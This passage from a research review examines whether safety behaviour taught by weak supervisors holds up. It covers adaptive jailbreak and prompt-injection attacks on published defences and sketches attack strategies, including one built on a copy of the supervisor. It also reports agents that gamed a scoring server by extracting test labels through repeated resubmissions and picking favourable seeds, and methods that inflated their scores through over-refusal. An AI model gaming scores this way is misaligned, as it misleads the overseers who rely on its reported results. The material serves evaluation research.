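To test privacy, the researchers trained models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They then gave each model the beginning of an email and measured how much of the rest it reproduced, called the extraction rate. A higher rate means the model leaks more.

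| Privacy training | Supervisor's extraction rate | Student's extraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 18% | 45% |
| Supervisor only | 14% | 44% |
| Both models | 14% | 26% |

The ceiling model was also less private than the supervisor. PGR's denominator is then negative, so the score no longer has its usual meaning.

The main reason is that larger models memorise more of their training text. The other properties were measured on a shared test set, but privacy was measured on each model's own training data. Privacy training limits each email's influence on a model and adds noise during training. Applying it only to the supervisor barely helped, because it protected the supervisor's emails but not the separate set used to train the student.

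Pretraining may have contributed too. Pythia models were pretrained on the Pile, a text collection that includes Enron emails, so the larger models may have memorised some of these emails before the experiment began.

The privacy result therefore provides little evidence about whether students learn safe behaviour from weak labels. A student can use labels to learn which requests are harmful, but the labels can't stop it from memorising the text it trains on.

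### Attacks that transfer poorly

In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used BERT, an older language model, to show how much a fixed attack set can overstate the robustness of models it wasn't built against. They trained three copies on the same SST-2 data, changing only the random seed, then attacked them with TextFooler, one of the five programs used to build AdvGLUE++.

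| Copy of BERT | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on attacks built against copy 1 | Accuracy on attacks built against that copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.04% | 5.66% | 5.66% |
| 2 | 91.10% | 45.36% | 3.46% |
| 3 | 90.94% | 45.80% | 2.97% |

Copies 2 and 3 look far more robust than copy 1 on the fixed set, but all three are about equally vulnerable to attacks built for each copy. If copy 1 were the supervisor, copy 2 the student and copy 3 the ceiling model, the PGR on the fixed set would be 99%, even though all three had the same architecture and training labels.

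Training on altered examples can also seem more effective than it is. Si and colleagues found that models trained this way did well on the fixed set, but when TextFooler generated new attacks against each model, the training raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 only from 2.97% to 9.01%.

AdvGLUE++ shouldn't produce such an extreme distortion in the Pythia experiments, because its attacks weren't built against the supervisor, the student or the ceiling model. But the attacks may transfer better to some Pythia models than to others. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising duplicate questions was 23.14% on attacks built against Alpaca and 68.76% on those built against Vicuna.

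More recent models show the same problem. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built 10,093 altered inputs against Jev, a model designed to choose between given answers, and tested them unchanged on five similar models. At least one alteration worked on 36.6% of the test items for Jev, but on 12.5% to 22.5% for the others. The lower rates don't show whether the other models were more robust or just different from Jev.

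Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, interpret a similar result as a form of robustness. They found that CLIP image models with no robustness training kept most of their accuracy on images altered to fool CLIP models with a different architecture. This may protect the models against someone who attacks a different model, but it doesn't show that they would withstand attacks aimed at them.

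Howe and colleagues also used Pythia classifiers but fitted the attacks to each model. Without robustness training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million, and on a task that compares word lengths, size made no clear difference. The advantage that Pawelczyk and colleagues found without special training may therefore not extend to other tasks or stronger attacks.

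### Repeated texts and changed answers

The 14M supervisor's 71% on AdvGLUE++ is suspiciously high. GPT-4 averaged between 56% and 63% on the same six tasks, depending on which model the attacks targeted. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the supervisor was trained on these tasks and GPT-4 wasn't, but it's hard to believe that such a small model is more robust than GPT-4.

Repeated texts may explain part of the score. AdvGLUE++ has about 2,000 to 15,000 examples per task, but *DecodingTrust* drew them from at most 1,000 original texts per task, so many texts must appear several times with different alterations. Pawelczyk and colleagues do not mention keeping all versions of a text in the same split. If they split the data at random, the models had trained on other versions of many test examples. This could also favour the student over its supervisor, since larger models memorise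 more.

Altering a text can change its correct answer, so some apparent errors may not be errors. Lan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if two other language models, shown the altered input, still gave the original answer. Without this check, the attack success rate for Jev would have been 69.7% instead of 36.6%. They used TextFooler and another program that was also used to create AdvGLUE++, so AdvGLUE++ may also contain altered texts whose labels are no longer correct. These could lower the scores of the most capable models, which are more likely to detect the change in meaning.

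### From classification to refusal

All the robustness tests in *Generalizing Trust* are classification tasks. They are closer to what a filter does when it labels requests as harmful or harmless than to what a chatbot does when it refuses a harmful request. A typo that makes a model misread a film review also has little in common with a role-play prompt that gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions.

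In a later version of the study, Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) again concluded that training both models improves the transfer of robustness and fairness, but not privacy. No one appears to have replicated the experiments with larger supervisors or with chatbots that refuse harmful requests.

Such a replication could use stored attacks, but they should come from several unrelated source models, and the researchers should report results separately for each source. If the student beat its supervisor on attacks from only one source, a likely explanation would be that those attacks transferred poorly to the student. The researchers should also report how many requests each model refused before the attack but answered after it, so that they don't mistake a generally more cautious student for a more robust one.

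## Robustness to attacks optimised against each model

An attacker who wants a harmful answer from a particular chatbot can start with inputs that broke other models, find out how the chatbot's developer trained it, send hundreds of variations and build on whichever comes closest. The success rate of a fixed attack set is therefore a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, and for language models the true rate can be far higher.

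### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of them guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as an email it has to summarise. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, guard against jailbreaks. The defences work in four ways:

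- Prompting defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add instructions or markers to the model's input.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) adjust the model's weights using examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate models that flag suspicious text.
- Secret checks (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden test whose result should change if the input contains an attack.

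All the attacks repeat a loop in which they score the model's responses to a batch of inputs, then build the next batch from the most promising inputs. A gradient attack uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to the text would improve the score. A reinforcement learning attack uses the scores to train an attacker model. In a search attack, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts. People can also follow the loop themselves, and more than 500 did so in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

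The table shows the eight defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which a model uses tools such as email. The search attack could use up to 800 queries on each of 80 scenarios. The MetaSecAlign row is for a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, and the other rows are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column counts only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to success |
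|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The remaining four defences did no better. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attack got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

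The MetaSecAlign result is the most relevant in the table to weak-to-strong training, because it tests behaviour that a model learned. The search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign, compared with 100% against the original Llama model. Testing with only the fixed attack would have overstated the protection from training, because that attack's success rate fell from 35% to 5%. Training did slow the search attack, raising the median number of queries from 14 to 37.

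PIGuard resisted attack best, but partly by making the model less useful. Gemini completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it couldn't have revealed any difference between the defences. The search attack succeeded against it in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the 12 defences, because they followed each defence's own test procedure where they could and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work.

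### What an adaptive evaluation requires

The attacker should know how the defence works, since real attackers may learn this from publications or by experimenting. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Llama 3.3 70B protected by the MELON defence, their search for attacks succeeded in 76% of scenarios without this knowledge and in 95% with it.

Evaluators also need to state the attacker's budget and keep it equal across models. Chouldechova and colleagues compare mismatched conditions to a medical study that reports three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for the other. Equal budgets are easy to define for similar attacks but not for very different ones. Greedy Coordinate Gradient typically runs 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, so a limit of 1,000 queries would rule it out. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted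 to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break.

A robustness evaluation needs more than one attack method, because models have different weaknesses. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 11 jailbreak methods against five models, with up to 100 calls to the model for each request. Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request, succeeded on 71.0% of requests against one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and 54.5% against GPT-4o. TAP, in which a second model keeps revising the request, reversed the ranking, with success rates of 22.5% against the gpt-oss model and 85.0% against GPT-4o. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task, succeeded on 97.0% of requests against the gpt-oss model and 98.5% against GPT-4o. An evaluator who used only Best-of-N or only TAP would have reported a large difference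 in safety that nearly disappears under the strongest attack.

An attacker needs only one method that works, so the figure reported for each model should be the highest success rate of any method at a given budget. Even small changes to a method can affect its success rate. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how other researchers reached 100% success against Circuit Breakers by making three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation.

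### Success by number of attempts

A single success rate doesn't show how quickly an attack works. He and colleagues therefore calculate it for every budget *B* up to 100:

success at budget *B* = (requests that the attack breaks within *B* calls) / (all requests)

They count calls to the target model because every attack without access to the weights needs them, and because companies restrict them through quotas and account suspensions. Which attack is more successful can depend on the number of calls. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% versus 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% versus 96.0%).

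Researchers have to measure these curves, because the first point doesn't determine the rest. If attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of succeeding in every case, then

success at budget *B* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*B*

The security firm Gray Swan measured prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rate probably grows more slowly because some cases are much harder to break than others, so the first attempts break the easy ones and leave the hard ones. Some researchers have extrapolated from 100 attempts to 1,000 by assuming a power law, but *Escaping Alignment*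 (2026) finds that success rates don't follow a clean one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also reports success by number of attempts, using stored prompt injections collected by Gray Swan:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

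The gap between the best and worst of these models grows from half a point with one attempt to 5.5 points with 15. With few attempts, the gap can therefore be too narrow for a stable PGR.

Other evaluators measure how much effort it takes to break a model. The nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and a skilled attacker might pay less.

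Government testers have also found large differences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. The Decoder reports that in a 2026 test of GPT-5.5, the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

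The cost of breaking a model is informative by itself but awkward to turn into a PGR, because the result depends on the scale. Suppose it costs $60 to break a supervisor and $300 to break its student, while $14,000 isn't enough to break the ceiling model. The student has recovered at most 1.7% of the gap in dollars, or at most 30% if each doubling of the cost counts equally. Success rates at fixed budgets avoid this choice of scale.

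### Attacking all three models

To measure how much robustness a student recovers, researchers would attack the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model separately:

1. Collect harmful requests for scoring, and a separate set on which to develop the attacks.
2. Choose several attack methods. For each, fix the attacker's access, computing power and number of calls.
3. Start every method from scratch against each of the three models.
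4. Record how many calls it takes to get the first harmful answer to each request. Have a person or a second judge confirm that the answer is harmful, and continue the attack if it isn't.
5. At each budget, use the most successful method against each model to calculate PGR.
6. Repeat the attacks with different random seeds, because results can vary widely between runs.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a new attacker against every combination of model and defence, using 15 harmful behaviours, and tested each attacker on 85 others. Any calls made during such training should also count towards the budget.

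The confirmation in step 4 matters more as the budget grows. If a judge wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false success in *K* attempts as

1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*

If the judge wrongly marks 0.1% of safe responses as harmful, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each. An adaptive attacker might find the judge's mistakes more often than chance would, because it optimises for the judge's score. Nasr and colleagues saw their attackers exploit flaws in the scoring, so they checked every successful attack by hand.

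If *A*(*B*) is a model's attack success rate at budget *B*, then

PGR at *B* = (*A*(*B*) of supervisor − *A*(*B*) of student) / (*A*(*B*) of supervisor − *A*(*B*) of ceiling model)

In a made-up example, each attempt on any request has a 30% chance of success against the supervisor and a 1% chance against the student. The ceiling model never gives a harmful answer to 60% of the requests, and on the other 40%, each attempt has a 0.5% chance. If attempts are independent, the success rates are:

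| Attempts per request | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 97% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 92% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.4% | 15.8% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 39.7% | 0% |

With one attempt, the student seems to recover almost all of the ceiling model's robustness. After 1,000 attempts against the same models, it recovers none. A single attempt can hardly distinguish the two models because the student learned to refuse each request 99% of the time, whereas the ceiling model learned to refuse most requests every time.

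The table's first row covers people who ask once and give up, and the last covers a persistent attacker whom nobody blocks. If a company suspends accounts after a few dozen suspicious requests, the middle rows may be the most relevant, although an attacker could open more accounts.

A real adaptive attacker also learns between attempts, so its success rate can rise suddenly. Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel scored poorly early in training, then improved quickly once it found a few inputs that partly worked. A test that ended before that improvement would have made the defence look robust.

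### When a successful attack does more harm

Attack success rates count every harmful answer equally, but a capable student may give more useful instructions for a crime than its small supervisor could. To account for this, He and colleagues also grade answers from 0 to 1. For each request, they grade the first successful answer, or the last answer if the attack fails, using a rubric for whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer is.

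In this made-up example, severity is the average grade of the successful answers, and expected harm is severity multiplied by the success rate. For simplicity, failed attacks count as zero harm.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Severity | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected harm per request | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The student's PGR is 67% for attack success but −200% for expected harm. Attacks succeed twice as often against the student as against the ceiling model, and since the two are equally capable, that difference comes from the weak labels. Successful attacks cause more harm with the student than with the supervisor because the student is more capable, and better labels wouldn't change that.

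Grades like these are rough. A convincing answer can be wrong, so in fields such as chemistry, experts would need to check whether the instructions work. An attacker who continues after the first successful answer may also get a more harmful one.

### When a failed attack is a weak attack

If an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attacker may be too weak. Anthropic's results show how hard it is to tell which. Anthropic tested its models with Shade, an attack tool from Gray Swan, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each. It then repeated the test with a stronger version of Shade, which had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, for models that reason before answering and have no added safeguards against prompt injection.

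| Model | Older attacker: attempts | Older attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 56.87% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 | 86.87% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 90.93% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 | 19.47% | 36 |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 under the older attacker but much less safe under the stronger one. The older attacker wasn't fully adaptive, because Gray Swan had trained it against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged. But both attackers were trained on the test scenarios, an advantage Anthropic says real attackers usually lack.

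The Fable 5.1 results mostly reflect the behaviour of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives any request that a classifier flags as a possible cybersecurity risk. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8. Researchers measuring a PGR should switch off such routing, or they may compare the safeguards around the models instead of what the models learned.

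A weak attacker can distort a PGR in either direction. Suppose the best possible attacks would succeed against the supervisor, student and ceiling model 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, for a PGR of 50%. If the attacker finds only half of the successful attacks on the student, the student's measured rate falls to 25% and the measured PGR rises to 92%. If the supervisor is too small to follow the attacker's elaborate prompts, its measured rate may be too low, which would lower the PGR. Giving the attacker the same budget for each model doesn't solve this problem, because the same attack method may work better on one model than another.

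Researchers can check how strong an attack is by testing it on a model with known weaknesses. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the search attack broke GPT-5 Mini in only 75% of scenarios without any defence. The attack's 47% success rate with Spotlighting in place therefore partly reflects the limits of the search, and Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise it.

Skilled people can find successful attacks that an automated search misses. The search attack and human competitors both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one competitor succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search ran only once. But the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. In a weak-to-strong study, people could focus on requests where automated attacks failed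 against the student or the ceiling model.

However, human effort is hard to equalise. In the competition, 9.3% of attacks submitted against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the two challenges probably attracted different people or different amounts of effort. Researchers should therefore assign attackers at random to the supervisor, student and ceiling model, without telling them which one they are attacking.

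### Implications for weakly supervised models

No published study appears to have run an adaptive attack on a safety model trained with weak labels. The available evidence comes from defences built with ordinary supervision. Most of it concerns prompt injection, where the model has to ignore hidden instructions rather than refuse its user's requests.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all used training examples designed to teach robustness, yet adaptive attacks succeeded against them at least 96% of the time. A student trained on weak labels for similar examples would probably be no more robust. But we can infer little about PGR from this, because a ceiling model trained in the same way might fail just as often.

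Researchers also shouldn't expect the student's greater capability to protect it. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on safeguard testing published by FAR.AI, attributes recent improvements to companies' effort and investment rather than to more capable models. Some of that investment went into separate classifiers, which a student trained only on weak labels wouldn't have.

Training against new attacks might help. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on image models, only training that optimised new attacks as it went produced meaningful robustness. With weak supervision, the supervisor would have to label those attacks. If an input fools the supervisor as well as the student, the supervisor will label a harmful answer as safe, and training will reinforce the mistake.

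An attacker with a copy of the supervisor could also search for harmful requests that it misclassifies and try those on the student first, since students tend to inherit errors that are regular enough to imitate. The search would make no calls to the student, so a company monitoring the student wouldn't see it. An adaptive evaluation should include this attack and report calls to the supervisor separately. If the requests that the supervisor misclassifies break the student much more often than they break the ceiling model, the weak labels have created a vulnerability that correct labels would have avoided.

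## What happens when researchers optimise the score

An adaptive attacker tries many inputs and keeps the ones that work. Researchers do something similar when they try many training methods and report the one with the highest score. That score reflects luck as well as merit, so it tends to be too high even if nobody cheats. Two studies from 2026 used teams of AI agents for this search, which can try far more methods than people can.

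### How choosing the best result inflates PGR

Suppose a supervisor's true accuracy is 70%, a student's is 80% and a ceiling model's is 90%, so the student's true PGR is 0.5, or 50%. On a test set of 1,000 examples, the student's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is 0.063 on the PGR scale. If researchers train *N* equally good versions of the student and report only the best, then on average

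reported PGR = true PGR + *c* × standard error

The highest of *N* random draws from a normal distribution typically lies *c* standard errors above the mean, where *c* is 1.54 for 10 versions, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The gap is narrower in the last column of the table, with the supervisor at 77.5% and the ceiling model at 82.5%.

| Versions tried | Reported PGR, 20-point gap | Reported PGR, 5-point gap |
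|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.32 |

With the narrow gap, the best of 100 versions appears to beat the ceiling model, although its true PGR is still 0.5. The reward-model experiments by Le and colleagues had gaps this narrow. The example assumes that the versions make independent errors and that the other two scores are exact. Versions of one model usually miss many of the same questions, so the real inflation would be smaller.

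New test examples from the same source would expose this kind of luck, because the winner's score would fall back towards 0.5. A method that exploits a quirk of the dataset would still score well, since the new examples would share the quirk.

### Agents that searched for a higher PGR

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI agents looked for better ways to train a student on weak labels. Each agent was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that could propose methods, write code, train models and share its findings with the others. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion.

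The agents worked on chat preferences, where a model judges which of two answers is better. This tests general quality more than safety. The researchers held out two other tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems are correct, to see if the methods transferred. Each task had a matched and a shifted test set.

| Task | Training data and matched test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
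| Chat preferences | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

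Both figures combine matched and shifted examples, so they don't show how much of the gain survived the shift. Once the agents began choosing methods by their scores on the shifted examples, those examples no longer tested performance on unfamiliar data. The comparison with people also favours the agents, because they could try many more methods and keep the best.

### A high-scoring method step by step

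Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The one that scored 0.93 works like this:

1. Show the strong model each pair of answers in both orders, and train a simple classifier on its hidden states without using any labels. The classifier has to reverse its verdict when the answers swap places.
2. The classifier can't tell which of its two verdicts means "better", so choose the reading that agrees with the supervisor on most pairs.
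3. Give each pair a weight. The weight is high if the classifier and the supervisor agree and at least one of them is confident, and very low if they disagree.
4. Train the student briefly on the supervisor's labels, using highly weighted pairs more often.
5. Make small random changes to the student's weights, and move towards those that make its verdicts more confident and more consistent between the two orders.
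6. Repeat everything with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

In step 5, let *p* be the probability the student gives to the first answer being better, and *q* the same probability after the answers swap places. The score for a pair is

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *q*)|) × |2*p* − 1|

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the student prefers the same answer both times and scores 0.8. If *q* is 0.6, it prefers whichever answer comes first, and its score falls to 0.4.

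The supervisor contributes fairly little to this method. Its labels determine which verdict means "better", help weight the pairs and guide one short round of training. The rest of the signal comes from the strong model's own consistency, so the method should fail where the strong model has no clear concept for the labels to identify.

Averaging 16 models can raise accuracy whichever labels they were trained on. For a fair comparison, the ceiling model would need the same averaging and a similar amount of tuning. Otherwise, part of the PGR reflects how much effort went into the student.

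### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

To see how far the gains depended on the chat data, the researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and coding. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much weaker on code.

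The mathematics result makes it unlikely that the gain on chat preferences was mostly luck. The coding result shows how much a method's PGR can drop on another task, even with the same supervisor and student.

The method was less successful in a test on Claude Sonnet 4, which used Anthropic's own training systems and data on which chat answers are more helpful. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example, then combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's preference to produce a corrected label. The best version improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the model's preferences on this data were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences might have helped.

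Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at this scale. Either way, one attempt with one method isn't enough to conclude that the agents' ideas fail on larger models.

### Shortcuts the agents found

The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' working environment. To get a PGR, an agent had to send its predictions to a separate server, which it could do any number of times. The agents then took shortcuts that none of the researchers had foreseen.

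One way to raise the score was to choose favourable random seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, used the version with the best test score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Each round passed information from the test set into training, although the agent never saw a test label.

Agents also extracted labels directly by changing the prediction for a single example, resubmitting everything and checking whether the PGR rose or fell. With 1,000 test examples and a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling model, one extra correct answer raises PGR by 0.005, which is easy to see if the server reports enough decimal places. About 1,000 submissions would reveal every label, but the agents extracted labels only for the five examples they were least certain about.

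Other shortcuts did not use the supervisor at all. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could choose that. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which language model had probably written them and found which groups were more often right.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But a shifted test set didn't reliably expose the shortcuts, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the shifted versions. If the most common answer is usually right on both easy and hard problems, a student that chooses it can score well on both without having learned anything from its supervisor.

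When researchers can score methods on a held-out test set as often as they like, it becomes a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Its score still helps them choose, but no longer estimates how well the chosen method will do on new data. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, they rationed their submissions and used the same shortcuts.

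### Optimising safety benchmarks without a weak supervisor

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), applied a similar search to safety. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including jailbreaks, deception and following instructions hidden in a document. Most of their methods used the trained model's own answers, and the rules banned them from copying answers from a stronger model. Because no weak supervisor was involved, the study shows what optimising a safety score does, but not how much a student learns from weak labels.

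Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per method. They saw scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test examples. Each score was the share of headroom closed, where headroom is the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks would get 40% rather than 57%. A method that failed to improve on one of the benchmarks would get zero.

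For jailbreaks, the agents trained Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and saw scores on HarmBench and two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that the best of 152 methods closed 67% of the headroom. The best of seven ideas from experienced researchers closed 10%, but those researchers had to submit a single written proposal without seeing any results.

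Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' scores are too high because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. They therefore added three further tests:

- A hidden benchmark that the agents never heard of, which for jailbreaks was StrongREJECT. For all ten problems, the method that led on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one.
- A larger model trained with the same method. For jailbreaks this was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, 1.8 times the size of Phi-4-mini, and it also improved on StrongREJECT.
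- An audit with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst response from 1 to 10. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every problem and length.

Chen and colleagues compared the leading methods on the hidden benchmark and used the one with the best score for the audit and the larger model. They point out that this made the benchmark a validation set for that choice, leaving the Petri audit as the only test that nobody had used to select anything.

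The jailbreak benchmarks use prepared attacks, and the Petri auditor invents a new disguise for a harmful request instead of optimising one against the model. Neither shows how well the trained models would withstand an adaptive attack.

### Optimising a single benchmark

The gains depended on using several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one prompt injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the headroom on a second benchmark, and on a third it made performance worse by 11.9% of the headroom.

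The researchers repeated the experiment for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, and each team saw scores on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three measures it had not optimised: the other two benchmarks and the share of harmless requests that the model answered. On average, these scores barely changed. For every team, one rose and two fell, so each winner did worse than the untrained model on at least one of the other attack benchmarks.

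A model can also score well on a single benchmark by refusing everything. The researchers rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On StrongREJECT, these methods closed 95.2% of the headroom, compared with 43.1% for the accepted ones. With one rejected method, the model answered 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

The equivalent mistake for a weakly supervised student would be to choose its training method by PGR on one harmlessness dataset. Le and colleagues' results with the confidence loss already pointed to this risk, even without a large search.

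### When a higher score stops meaning safer behaviour

For two of the ten problems, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri audits on weaker methods from the agents' rankings. The table gives the average audit score, where lower is safer.

| Problem | Untrained model | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

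Methods in the middle of the ranking were about as safe in the audit as the winners, so the search's later gains in benchmark score brought little or no extra safety. Those gains may have come from luck or from details of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as a limit on how safe these small models can become, and stress that four methods per problem are too few to tell. The lowest-ranked method for deception had a slightly positive benchmark score but made the model worse than no training.

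The search also produced methods that reduced general abilities by about as much as the rules allowed. A method passed the check on general abilities unless its score was clearly below the untrained model's, which in practice allowed drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including jailbreaks.

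The same thing happened with refusals when 12 agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, a larger model, to improve on ten safety measures at once. The best accepted version had an over-refusal score of 1.047, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model, and passed only because the lower end of its margin of error just reached the limit. When many methods are tested against a limit using noisy measurements, the best-scoring method that passes is likely to be slightly over the limit.

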